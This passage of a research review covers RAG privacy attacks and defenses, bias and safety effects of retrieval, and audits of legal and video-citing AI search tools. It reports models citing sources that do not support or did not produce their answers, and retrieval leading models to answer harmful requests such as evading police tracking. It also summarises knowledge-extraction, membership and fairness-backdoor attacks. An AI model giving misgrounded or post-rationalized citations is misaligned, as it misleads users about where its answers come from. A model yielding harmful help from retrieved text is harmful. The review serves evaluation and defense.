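*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) is the best comparison of text defenses, testing four of them against six extraction attacks. The most protective was a similarity threshold, which discards retrieved passages that don't match the query closely enough. Extraction dropped sharply for most attacks at a cosine similarity of 0.3 and came close to zero at 0.5 or above, but the system also found far fewer of the passages that honest users needed.

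A similarity threshold might stop the random queries in *Beyond Text*, although an operator would need a separate threshold for images. It can't stop a membership test that submits an exact copy of a stored image, because that query has the highest possible similarity.

Another text defense uses a language model to screen each question and reject those that appear to ask for stored documents. In tests by Qi and colleagues, this stopped nearly all attacks except one whose queries look like ordinary questions. Al-Lawati and Wang tried the same idea on their two image attacks. GPT-5.2 and Llama Guard 4, a safety model from Meta, flagged the request for a caption as malicious. None of the five screening models flagged the membership question, which asks whether two pictures match, as many honest users would. The test used only one wording of each attack. It also included no harmless questions,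 so it doesn't show how often such a screen would reject legitimate users.

Instructing the generator not to reveal its context has worked less well for images than for text. For text, Anderson and colleagues told the model not to reveal whether a passage was in its context, and the share of stored medical questions that Llama 3 8B revealed fell from 95% to 9%. The instruction backfired on Flan-UL2. The model said yes to fewer stored items (67% instead of 100%), but its false-alarm rate fell from 61% to 2%, so an attacker could trust a yes far more. When Al-Lawati and Wang gave their vision-language models a similar instruction, none of the models refused. They call the experiment preliminary, and the difference may come from the models or the wording of the instruction as much as from the medium.

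In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, summarizing documents before passing them to the generator cut untargeted extraction by about half but helped little against targeted attacks. A summary tends to keep the important facts, which are often the private ones. In one case, more personal information leaked with summaries than without. The equivalent for images would be to replace each picture with a description, which would prevent direct copies and remove voices and faces but leave the indirect leak in place. Reranking did almost nothing to protect text and, as the caption test shows, protected images only when it dropped the right one.

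Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a filter. A procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two collections $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of outputs $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are, the less anyone can learn about a single record. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a tiny $\delta$, adding or removing one patient's record can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most about 2.7.

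Ngong, Reza and Near (2026) applied differential privacy to images, though for a different purpose. In *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning*, they used hundreds of private examples to teach vision-language models a task, after compressing the examples into a single noisy summary of the model's internal activity. On VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people, accuracy was 35% without examples, 55% with unprotected examples and 50% with protected ones at $\varepsilon=1$, so the protected examples gave three quarters of the improvement that unprotected ones did.

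Differential privacy suits that task because no single example matters much, but RAG often depends on a single record. If only one document states the European margin, a system that must behave almost the same with or without that document can't reliably give the answer. Differential privacy is better suited to questions that draw on many records, such as which treatment usually works for a condition.

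*Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (2024) proposes replacing the stored texts with synthetic ones, to keep the useful content while removing personal information. With images, an operator would have to check that a synthetic scan still showed the disease correctly and no longer resembled the patient's own scan. The disagreements between pixel and feature measures in *Beyond Text* suggest that the second check would be difficult.

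Encrypted retrieval addresses a different threat. It can protect documents and vectors from someone who copies the database or from the company that hosts it, and because it works on stored data, it can apply to images as well as text. But the generator needs the retrieved item in readable form to answer from it. Every attack described here starts at that point, with a user the system has already agreed to serve.

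## Biased and unsafe answers after retrieval

A RAG system can also do harm even when nobody attacks it and its documents are genuine. Its answers may treat groups of people unequally, or retrieval may lead a model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers have tested both problems directly on text RAG, but each of the closest multimodal experiments covers only part of a system.

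### Where bias enters

When a company uses RAG to suggest job candidates, bias can come from the collection, for example if past reviews in it praise men for leadership and women for helpfulness. It can also come from the retriever, if it favors résumés from one group, or from the generator, if it draws a stereotyped conclusion from balanced evidence. Zhou and colleagues note that retrieval often makes answers more accurate without making them fairer, and that most systems select evidence only for relevance.

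Ranking can turn a small difference between documents into a large imbalance in what the generator receives. Suppose five men and five women are equally qualified for a job, but the men's résumés happen to use slightly more of the advertisement's vocabulary, so the retriever ranks men first, second, third, fifth and eighth. If the generator receives the top five résumés, only one will be a woman's, although half the candidates are women.

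Women's share of attention may be even smaller. A common measure of exposure gives rank $r$ a weight of $1/\log_2(r+1)$, which is 1 for first place and 0.43 for fourth. The top five weights add up to 2.95, so the one woman on the list, in fourth place, gets 15% of the exposure. These weights suit people who read search results from the top. A language model may favor the last item, as Lee, Yoon and Kim found for several models, so the same list could help or hurt her depending on the generator.

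*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) applies a similar idea to image search. It rewrites captions to remove any mention of gender, searches for matching photographs, and measures how far the top 100 results depart from the collection:

$$\text{Skew}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max_a\left|\log\frac{\hat p_a}{p_a}\right|$$

Here $T$ is the set of queries, $p_a$ is group $a$'s share of the collection, and $\hat p_a$ is its share of the results. For the list of candidates, the women's term is $|\ln(0.2/0.5)|=0.92$ and the men's is 0.47, so the skew is 0.92. A list with the same proportions as the collection scores zero, even if both are only 10% women, so skew detects bias in the ranking but not in the collection.

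As one remedy, Haque, Fu and colleagues propose in *Fair RAG* to rerank the results so that, however many are taken from the top of the list, their mix of groups stays close to a target, and then to correct any remaining imbalance in the generator's output. This method requires knowing each item's group. A résumé may state it, but for photographs someone would have to guess gender or race from appearance.

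### Social bias after text retrieval

*No Free Lunch* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tested how much an operator can achieve by cleaning the collection. In one task, a model predicts from a student's background whether they scored high or low on a 2009 reading test. The system retrieves the five most similar records of other American students. The fair collection contains the real records, while the most biased one gives every girl a high score and every boy a low score.

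The simplest fairness measure is the difference between the shares of girls and boys whom the model predicts to score high:

$$\left|P(\hat y=\text{high}\mid\text{girl})-P(\hat y=\text{high}\mid\text{boy})\right|$$

The 2025 version of the paper gives this gap for several newer models, shown here in percentage points.

| Model | No retrieval | Real records | 20% biased | All biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
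| Qwen3-8B | 5.9 | 11.9 | 18.4 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.2 | 12.1 | 16.7 | 34.5 |
| Nemo | 3.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Biased records clearly widen the gap for three of the four models. The fourth, Llama 3.2 3B, had a gap of exactly zero without retrieval on all three of the paper's measures, which suggests that it gave nearly every student the same prediction. Its result therefore probably doesn't show that it resists biased records.

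The increase with real records is harder to interpret because accurate predictions would also show a gap if girls in the sample scored high more often. A second measure partly avoids this problem by counting only students who actually scored high. On that measure, Qwen3-8B's gap rose from 4.0 to 14.5 points with real records. The model's success at recognizing good readers therefore differed much more between girls and boys, which is unfair to individual students even if every record is true.

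A second task uses BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. In one scenario, a parent is deciding whether to lend a car to their child or their elderly mother, and the question is who was reckless. The scenario doesn't include enough information to tell, so the right answer is "not known." A model gave that answer without retrieval but chose the elderly mother after retrieving documents from the fair collection.

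Hu and colleagues attribute such changes to increased confidence, because models answered "not known" less often after retrieval. Their documents may have encouraged this. Each fair document is a short story that settles its own question and ends with a definite answer, such as "the answer is the son." Five of these in a row could teach a model to name somebody. Adding stories whose answer is "not known" would show whether retrieval itself causes the problem.

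The effect of fair documents on BBQ also varied between models. On a scale from −100 to 100, where higher scores mean more stereotyped answers, Qwen3-8B's average bias score rose from 2.6 to 12.3, while Qwen3-14B's rose only from 0.3 to 0.6. With only biased documents, Qwen3-14B's score was 12.4.

Hu and colleagues also report that biased documents about one social category can make answers about another less fair. For example, GPT-4o's answers about race became less fair when the collection contained biased documents about nationality. An operator who removed only racist documents could therefore still see more racial bias. But the detailed results are noisy. For Qwen3-8B, every change in the religion score is a multiple of about 11 points, which would happen if the score depended on only about 18 answers.

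In a third task, models continued a conversation after retrieving toxic dialogue, and several remedies reduced the toxicity of their responses. Asking for fairness in a sentence or two of the prompt lowered GPT-4o mini's average toxicity from 0.062 to between 0.034 and 0.049, on a scale from 0 to 1. Filtering the collection with commercial moderation tools lowered it less, to between 0.051 and 0.055. Summarizing the documents first also helped, apparently because the summarizing model left out the worst content. With images, the system would have to summarize descriptions of them, which could add stereotypes.

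An attacker can also cause bias deliberately. *Your RAG is Unfair* (Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor attack, which plants a hidden weakness for later use. The attack had a high success rate while the system remained useful and its evidence stayed relevant, so an operator who monitored only the usual quality measures could easily miss it.

### Dangerous questions and harmless documents

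A safe model can give unsafe answers even when it retrieves from a safe collection, as An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) showed in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*. They asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, first without retrieval and then with five paragraphs from English Wikipedia. They judged the answers with Llama Guard 2, an older version of Meta's safety model. Eight of the 11 models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, mostly for the worse.

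For 94.7% of the questions, none of the five paragraphs contained a harmful answer. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for seven of the models, with the retrieval results split by whether the documents were harmful.

| Model | No retrieval | Harmless documents | Harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
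| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Harmful documents are worse, but they are rare. Llama 3 8B's overall rate with retrieval is

$$0.947\times7.9\%+0.053\times31.5\%\approx9.2\%$$

and harmless documents account for about four fifths of it. Removing every harmful document from the collection would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

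An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. Sometimes a model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as drawing on an article about how police track vehicles to advise someone on evading them. Other times it added dangerous details from its parametric knowledge, even though the prompt told it to use only the documents. A single document could change a model's behavior, and more documents generally made it worse. An and colleagues suspect that safety training covers direct questions well but not requests to answer from sources.

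Gemma's low rate of unsafe answers is misleading, because it seems to be partly a result of the model being bad at using documents. On harmless questions, Gemma refused 22% of the time and was right only 43% of the time, while no other model refused more than 5%.

The experiment leaves some doubt about the cause because the prompts with and without retrieval differed in their instructions as well as their documents. The researchers also counted a document as harmful only if two model judges agreed, so some of the "harmless" ones may have contained useful details.

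*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) separated these possibilities by controlling which documents the models received. It gave five open models 346 harmful questions in four conditions: without documents, with a Wikipedia article that contained the answer, with articles on the same topic that didn't, and with random harmless articles. The table shows how often a model gave the correct, and therefore potentially dangerous, answer.

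| Model | No documents | Answer present | Same topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Random documents made every model safer, so a longer prompt can't be the whole explanation. Documents on the same topic had mixed effects. Three safety classifiers rated Qwen's answers clearly more harmful with these documents than with none, and Phi's slightly more harmful. The other three models' rates of harmful answers stayed about the same or fell. Qwen's accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, so many of its additional harmful answers probably lacked the specific information in the reference answer.

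The two studies may disagree partly because they used different kinds of questions. Those in *RAG-Safety-Bench* come from particular Wikipedia articles, and some are about the contents of a named book. A model that hasn't memorized the book can't supply that information without the article. An and colleagues used more general requests, which a model can often answer from what it learned in training. Both studies support testing a model again once it has documents, because its safety without them doesn't reliably predict its safety with them.

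A model can also refuse for different reasons. Without documents, Phi-4 refused one violent question because the request was harmful. It refused the same question when given random articles about gardening, but this time because the articles didn't mention the subject. Both replies are safe, but the second reason to refuse could disappear if a better search found relevant articles.

### Pronouns in *The Cost of Context*

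*The Cost of Context* tests "social fairness" in multimodal RAG using FACET, a set of photographs labeled with each person's gender and profession. A vision-language model receives a photograph of, say, a drummer and writes a short story about the drummer's workday. In the retrieval condition, it also receives the introduction to the Wikipedia article on that profession, in gender-neutral wording. The answer counts as correct if its pronouns match the labeled gender.

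| Model | Without text | With text | Right answers made wrong | Wrong answers made right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 84.9% | 84.3% | 5.4% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 90.2% | 90.9% | 2.6% | 31.1% |

(The main results name the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, while the appendix gives the same figures for the 3-billion one.)

These figures measure accuracy on pictures of people, but the paper doesn't report separate results for men and women, and the overall scores could hide a large gap. For example, suppose Qwen is shown 1,000 photographs, half of them of women, and is right for 85% of each group without text. At the published rates, adding the text makes about 46 right answers wrong and 40 wrong ones right, so overall accuracy is 84.4%. If the changes affect both groups equally, there is no gap. If all the new errors concern women and all the corrections concern men,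 accuracy is 93% for men and 76% for women.

The paper also suggests that models replace information in their input with occupational stereotypes. This is plausible, since a neutral article about a profession might lead a model to assume the gender typical of that profession. Testing this would require counting errors by profession and gender, to see whether models change women in male-dominated jobs to "he" more often than they change men in female-dominated jobs to "she." The prompt also told models to avoid gender-neutral pronouns, so they couldn't decline to guess.

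The "textual bias" in the paper's subtitle doesn't mean social prejudice. It refers to a model's tendency to rely on retrieved text over an image, and on the beginning or end of that text over the middle. The paper traces this to attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. If $A_i$ is the weight on token $i$ and $V$ is the set of image tokens, the image's share is

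$$M_{\text{vis}}=\sum_{i\in V}A_i$$

The attention weights add up to one, so adding text tends to reduce the image's share. A second measure, sharpness, is how concentrated the remaining attention is on a few regions of the image, and it also fell. However, both measures looked the same for right and wrong answers. The paper concludes that many right answers are lucky, because the model copied from a part of the text that happened to be correct. The result could equally mean that these two measures don't explain why an answer goes wrong.

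In the medical experiment, MedGemma-4B described chest X-rays with five reports in its prompt. The middle report was the correct one for the X-ray being described, yet the model's average score rose only from 63.8 to 66.3. Accuracy was higher when the key evidence came at the end of the retrieved text.

The paper's remedy, BAIR, first runs the model without retrieved text to measure its attention to the image. When the text is present, BAIR moves attention to the image toward that level and reduces the influence of the text's beginning and end. This raised Qwen's FACET accuracy from 84.3% to 88.6% but barely changed DeepSeek's. Telling Qwen to prioritize the image had almost no effect. Without results by group, it isn't clear whether BAIR made either model fairer.

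### The same scenario in words and pictures

Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, tested whether a model is more likely to stereotype people shown in pictures than people described in text. They generated pictures of 12,640 BBQ scenarios, with ten versions of each. In one scenario, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The two people in a picture match in age, gender and race unless the test is about one of those traits.

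The researchers tested 23 open vision-language models with text alone, with the picture alone, and with the picture plus a neutral description of the scene. The evidence never settles the question, so the correct answer is always "unknown." The score, FaiR, is the share of answers that choose it:

$$\text{FaiR}=\frac{\text{neutral answers}}{\text{all answers}}$$

| Model | Text | Picture | Picture and neutral text |
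|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.950 | 0.852 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.938 | 0.800 | 0.846 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.956 | 0.542 | 0.564 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.909 | 0.384 | 0.525 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.477 | 0.066 | 0.056 |

Every model did worse with images, by 0.291 on average. The best model on text, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, lost 0.414, so a text test would have poorly predicted its behavior with images. Larger models did better within the Qwen2.5-VL family, but InternVL3.5-38B had the largest drop.

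Poor image recognition doesn't explain the drop. When Rezaei and colleagues asked seven of the models which person had the relevant characteristic, such as looking wealthier, the models were right at least 90% of the time. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 93% on this check but still almost never answered "unknown." Similarly, in the reading test by Lee, Yoon and Kim, models could transcribe pictures of text accurately but used them differently from ordinary text.

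FaiR measures abstention, though, and a model that abstains less isn't necessarily more prejudiced. It could choose between the two people at random. Rezaei and colleagues therefore also counted how often a model that did pick someone picked the stereotypical person. The average was 85% with text and 73% with pictures. Combining these figures with the average FaiR scores gives a rough breakdown of all answers:

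| Answer | Text | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 79% | 50% |
| Stereotypical person | 18% | 36% |
| The other person | 3% | 14% |

Stereotyped answers roughly doubled, which is serious. But the margin by which stereotyped answers exceeded opposite ones grew from about 15 to 22 points, much less than the 29-point fall in abstention. This calculation is approximate because it multiplies averages taken over models and because the stereotype labels don't cover every scenario.

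The comparison nearly isolates the medium, but the two versions differ in a few other ways. The text version tells a story and names the two people in the answer options, while the picture version leaves out the story and offers "left," "right" and "unknown." Adding a neutral description raised the average score by only 0.047, so the missing story probably explains a small part of the gap. The generated people may also differ in expression or clothing. Because "unknown" is always correct, a model that never answered would score perfectly. *Melange* shares this weakness with several of TRC Bench's scores.

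*Melange* includes the picture in the question and gives the models no documents, so it doesn't test retrieval. Its results can't show whether a retrieved photograph would lead to more stereotyped answers than a retrieved paragraph.

### Partial tests of multimodal systems

None of these experiments measures how a complete multimodal RAG system treats different groups. *Bias Is a Subspace* examines which images a system retrieves but not the text a generator produces about them.

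Hu and colleagues and *Melange* both use BBQ, so combining their experiments would be fairly straightforward. Researchers could present each scenario as text or as a picture, with no retrieved documents, with documents as text, or with documents as images. Retrieval and pictures each made some models less likely to answer "unknown." If these effects add up, a multimodal system could be considerably more biased than either study suggests. The combined effect would be smaller if retrieval changes few answers once a picture is present.

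The two safety studies, by An and colleagues and by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, used only text. Images can also weaken refusals. In MultiTrust-X's privacy test, several models refused far less often when a picture accompanied the request. A direct test could repeat the four conditions of *RAG-Safety-Bench* with its documents rendered as page images. It would have to record why a model refused, since some models may fail to read the page.

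## Audits of products that cite their sources

Researchers usually test RAG on systems they have built, which lets them choose the documents and watch each stage. In an audit, they test a finished product from the outside. One audit examined legal research tools that answer from text, and another examined an AI search system that answers from YouTube videos. Both checked whether the sources a product cites support its answers.

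### Legal research tools in 2024

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States, began selling RAG assistants in late 2023. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero." Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims with 202 questions, which they registered publicly before the evaluation so that they couldn't pick questions the tools would fail:

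- 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice tests.
- 70 depended on the place or date, such as questions about overturned cases.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
- 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels.

The researchers ran the questions on LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI between March 22 and April 22, 2024, and on Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research between May 23 and 27. They graded the answers by hand. Another grader independently marked 48 answers and agreed with the original grades on 85% of them.

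An answer counts as a hallucination if it contains a false statement, such as that the US Constitution doesn't protect same-sex marriage, or if it is true but *misgrounded*, meaning that the cited source doesn't support it. For example, an answer is misgrounded if it correctly says that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Refusals and true answers without citations count as incomplete, and the last column below excludes them.

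| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both gave wrong or misgrounded answers to 17% of questions, but Ask Practical Law AI avoided many errors by not answering completely. Almost half of its complete answers were wrong or misgrounded. With 202 questions, the margin of error is about five points on the 17% and six on Westlaw's 33%, so Westlaw's higher rate isn't due to chance. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

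In most of the published examples, the tools cited real cases but misread them. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court held. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the decision that had struck it down. TRC Bench's citation F1, which checks only which documents a model names, would give both answers full credit for choosing the right case.

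The tools also failed at different stages. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Magesh and colleagues inferred these causes by comparing each answer with the list of documents the tool had retrieved, but they couldn't see which parts of those documents reached the model.

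### The vendors' objections

Thomson Reuters objected first that the researchers had tested the wrong product. The original version of the study, from May 2024, covered the company's Ask Practical Law AI but not its Westlaw tool. Ask Practical Law AI searches guides written by the company's lawyers and, according to Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, was never meant for research into cases and statutes. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) that the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company granted access around the time the study came out, and when the researchers tested the Westlaw tool, it had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

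LexisNexis objected to the definition. In a statement to Artificial Lawyer (*Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024), it said that "linked" means a user can open and review the citation, and that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination. Magesh and colleagues answer that by this standard, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be free of hallucinations. Their argument is stronger, because lawyers cite a case for what it holds, and a link shows only that the case exists.

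As a third objection, Thomson Reuters suggested that the study included types of question that customers rarely ask. It reported about 90% accuracy in internal tests based on how customers use the Westlaw tool. It didn't specify the types of question, but if it meant the false-premise and simple factual ones, excluding them wouldn't close the gap. The tool answered about 85 of the 202 questions accurately, and even if all 85 were among the other 150, its accuracy on those would be only 57%.

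Magesh and colleagues accept that 17% to 33% isn't an estimate of how often customers see a hallucination, because only the vendors know what customers ask. Their results show that RAG had not eliminated hallucinations in these products in spring 2024. The results don't cover the second version of Lexis+ AI, which LexisNexis released in late April 2024.

A newer test suggests that the problems didn't end with those versions. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law across the 50 states. Westlaw's survey tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%. Westlaw answered yes far too often, while Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws it should have. These scores may be slightly unfair. The official answer key, compiled by government lawyers, had missed some laws. The researchers corrected it mainly where it disagreed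 with STARA, a tool that some of them had helped to build, and this raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. Westlaw also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to leave out background that they gave the other tools.

### Claims that cite YouTube videos

In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) tested one system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with video search. They sent it 1,000 medical questions, 1,000 general ones and 109 about economics, and asked for claims supported by YouTube videos. Users don't usually ask for this, so the audit shows how the system behaves when it has to rely on video. Google has since released newer models.

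The researchers kept claims of at least 60 characters that cited a single video, which left 11,943 claim-video pairs. They transcribed each video with speech recognition and collected its title, description and upload date. Three model judges (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2) then decided whether this text supported the claim.

The share of claims rated unsupported depended heavily on which model was the judge. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast rated 3.7% to 6.5% of claims unsupported, depending on the subject, while GPT-5.2 rated 12.2% to 18.7% unsupported. Most of the difference concerns exaggerated claims. If a video suggests that a supplement may help some people sleep and the claim is that it improves sleep, a strict judge marks the claim as overstated and a lenient one accepts it. Overstatement made up 60% to 66% of the problems GPT-5.2 flagged. The other two judges mostly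 flagged specific details, such as a date or a name, that appeared nowhere in the video's text. Outright contradictions were a minority of the problems each judge flagged.

Comparisons with human annotators support the judges' rejections more strongly than their approvals. One annotator agreed with Gemini 3 Flash on 46 of 51 sampled claims it had rejected and on all 50 it had accepted. But as with the scores of 0 out of 50 on TRC Bench, finding no errors in so small a sample doesn't rule out an error rate of several percent, so the true share of unsupported claims could be more than double Gemini 3 Flash's figure.

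Claims were more likely to be unsupported when they were long, contained nouns that weren't in the video's text, or differed in meaning from the transcript. In the researchers' regression, a claim whose nouns all appeared in the source had roughly 5 to 20 times lower odds of being unsupported than a claim with none of its nouns in the source, with other features held equal. This fits their explanation that the model adds details from its parametric knowledge. But the result is partly circular, because the judges read the same transcripts. A claim based on a diagram that nobody describes aloud would differ from the transcript and be counted as unsupported, even if the diagram supported it.

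To check how much the missing visuals mattered, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the videos themselves for 997 claims, about half of which had been judged unsupported from text alone. About 125 more claims now had support, roughly a quarter of those previously rejected. Text is therefore an imperfect substitute for video, though most of the rejected claims still lacked support.

### Errors per answer and per claim

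The legal audit's 17% to 33% looks worse than the video audit's 3.7% to 18.7%, but the first range counts answers and the second counts claims. An answer with many claims can easily contain an error even if each claim is usually right. If a share $c$ of claims is unsupported, an answer has $m$ claims, and errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim is

$$1-(1-c)^m$$

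In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested a system using GPT-5 on questions about European data protection law. Only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported or contradicted, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one such claim. Its answers averaged 18 claims, so if errors were independent, about 24% of answers would contain one. The measured rate was lower, probably because errors tend to occur together.

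The video audit kept about four claims for each general question. The three judges found between 6.0% and 18.7% of these claims unsupported, so by the formula between 22% and 57% of general answers would contain at least one unsupported claim. That is no better than the legal tools, though the audits also measured different things. Magesh and colleagues checked whether answers were true, while Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello checked only whether a video supported each claim, so a claim that accurately repeated a video's bad medical advice would pass.

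*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) is a closer comparison for video. It checked 98,020 claims in Google's AI-written search summaries against the full text of the cited pages and found 11% inconsistent with their sources. Of all the claims, 7% were not mentioned on any cited page and 2.7% were contradicted by one. As with video, unsupported additions were more common than contradictions. The 11% falls in the middle of the range for video, but this test was more lenient in one respect, because any of the cited pages could support a claim. The problem occurs with both text and video, but these audits can't show which is worse.

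### Correct citations that didn't produce the answer

Even a claim that passes such an audit may not have come from the source it cites. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the system also retrieved the document and the document causally affected the statement. This is stricter than the usual meaning of "faithful" in RAG research, which requires only that an answer agree with the evidence. Wallat and colleagues use the term "post-rationalization" for cases where a model answers from memory and then finds a matching passage.

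Suppose a tenant asks how many days they have to respond to an eviction notice. The retriever returns a court rule that gives five days, and the system answers "five days" with a link to the rule. The citation is correct whether the model read the number in the rule or learned it in training and attached the rule afterward. To distinguish the two, a tester can change "five" to "ten" in the stored copy and ask again. If the answer becomes ten, it depends on the rule. If the system still answers five and cites the altered rule, the first answer probably came from training.

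The difference matters when the law changes and an operator replaces the old rule with the new one. A system that answers from memory would keep giving the old deadline, now with a link to a rule that contradicts it. The test isn't conclusive, however. A model that relied on the passage the first time might reject "ten" because it conflicts with its training.

The same test is harder with video. Suppose someone asks how long to keep weight off an ankle after an operation, and the system answers "six weeks" and cites a surgeon's 50-minute lecture. At 31:40, a slide shows "6 weeks" for 15 seconds while the surgeon says only that recovery takes a while. The citation is correct, but an auditor working only from the transcript would reject it. To find out whether the slide produced the answer, a tester would have to change only the 6 on the slide to an 8, make the system retrieve the altered copy,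 and check that the video's description doesn't mention six weeks. An outsider can't run this test on a surgeon's YouTube lecture, though a company can run it on its own training videos.

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model Cohere designed for RAG. They took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin," added it to a different passage, and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if the passage was random, and in 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited. Their conclusion that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful is too strong, because the figure measures how often the model cited a passage with a planted phrase, not how often an ordinary citation had no influence on the answer. It may also be reasonable to cite a relevant passage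 that now contains the answer.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with an added control and found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Search agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better than the model they started from. That makes sense, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether it comes from memory or from the document.

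Some products may add citations after writing the answer. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool does this, since it sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They think the tool wrote the sentence first and then suppressed citations to cases that Westlaw marks as bad law, which would leave the statements most likely to be wrong without a citation.

### Sentences, pages and hours of video

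How easily a reader can check a claim depends on what the citation points to. A quoted sentence takes a few seconds to read. A 500-word page takes about two minutes, or less if the reader can search it for a key term. An hour-long video can take an hour. An answer that cites six such videos without timestamps could take most of a working day to check, but only a minute and a half if it cited six 15-second clips instead. Many YouTube videos come with a searchable transcript, so Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello overstate the problem when they write that spoken content has no equivalent of text search. But a transcript wouldn't help with something shown only on screen, such as a surgeon's slide.

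A cited region of an image is small but not always quick to check. If a system cited the chart in the analyst's annual report with a tight box around the two European bars, the box would cut off the legend and axis, so the analyst couldn't confirm the margins from it.

A passage cited from a legal text can also mislead out of context. Westlaw's tool generated the claim that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*. The cited opinion contains those words, but the court was describing an announcement by the defendant. Someone who checked only that sentence might have missed the mistake. The most useful citation would mark the exact sentence, clip or region and show enough of the surrounding material to make its meaning clear.

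How closely text is tied to a source can also vary within one answer. In Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search feature, quotations link to individual comments, but the surrounding text summarizes and extends several comments at once, according to *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026). A reader can check a quotation with one click but may have to search all the listed sources to check a sentence of summary.

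The size of the cited unit also affects audit scores. A claim only needs support somewhere in the cited item, so larger items are easier to cite correctly. If a system cited the whole annual report for every claim about the company, nearly all its true claims would have correct citations, but those citations would barely help the analyst. Audits can therefore compare citation accuracy between products only if the products cite units of similar size.

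### What customers see and what only vendors know

Audits can reveal failures that TRC Bench can't, because most of the benchmark's tasks give the generator the documents it needs. The legal audit found that a product's retriever can return the wrong case, and that choices about answer length or citation display can make errors more frequent or harder to notice.

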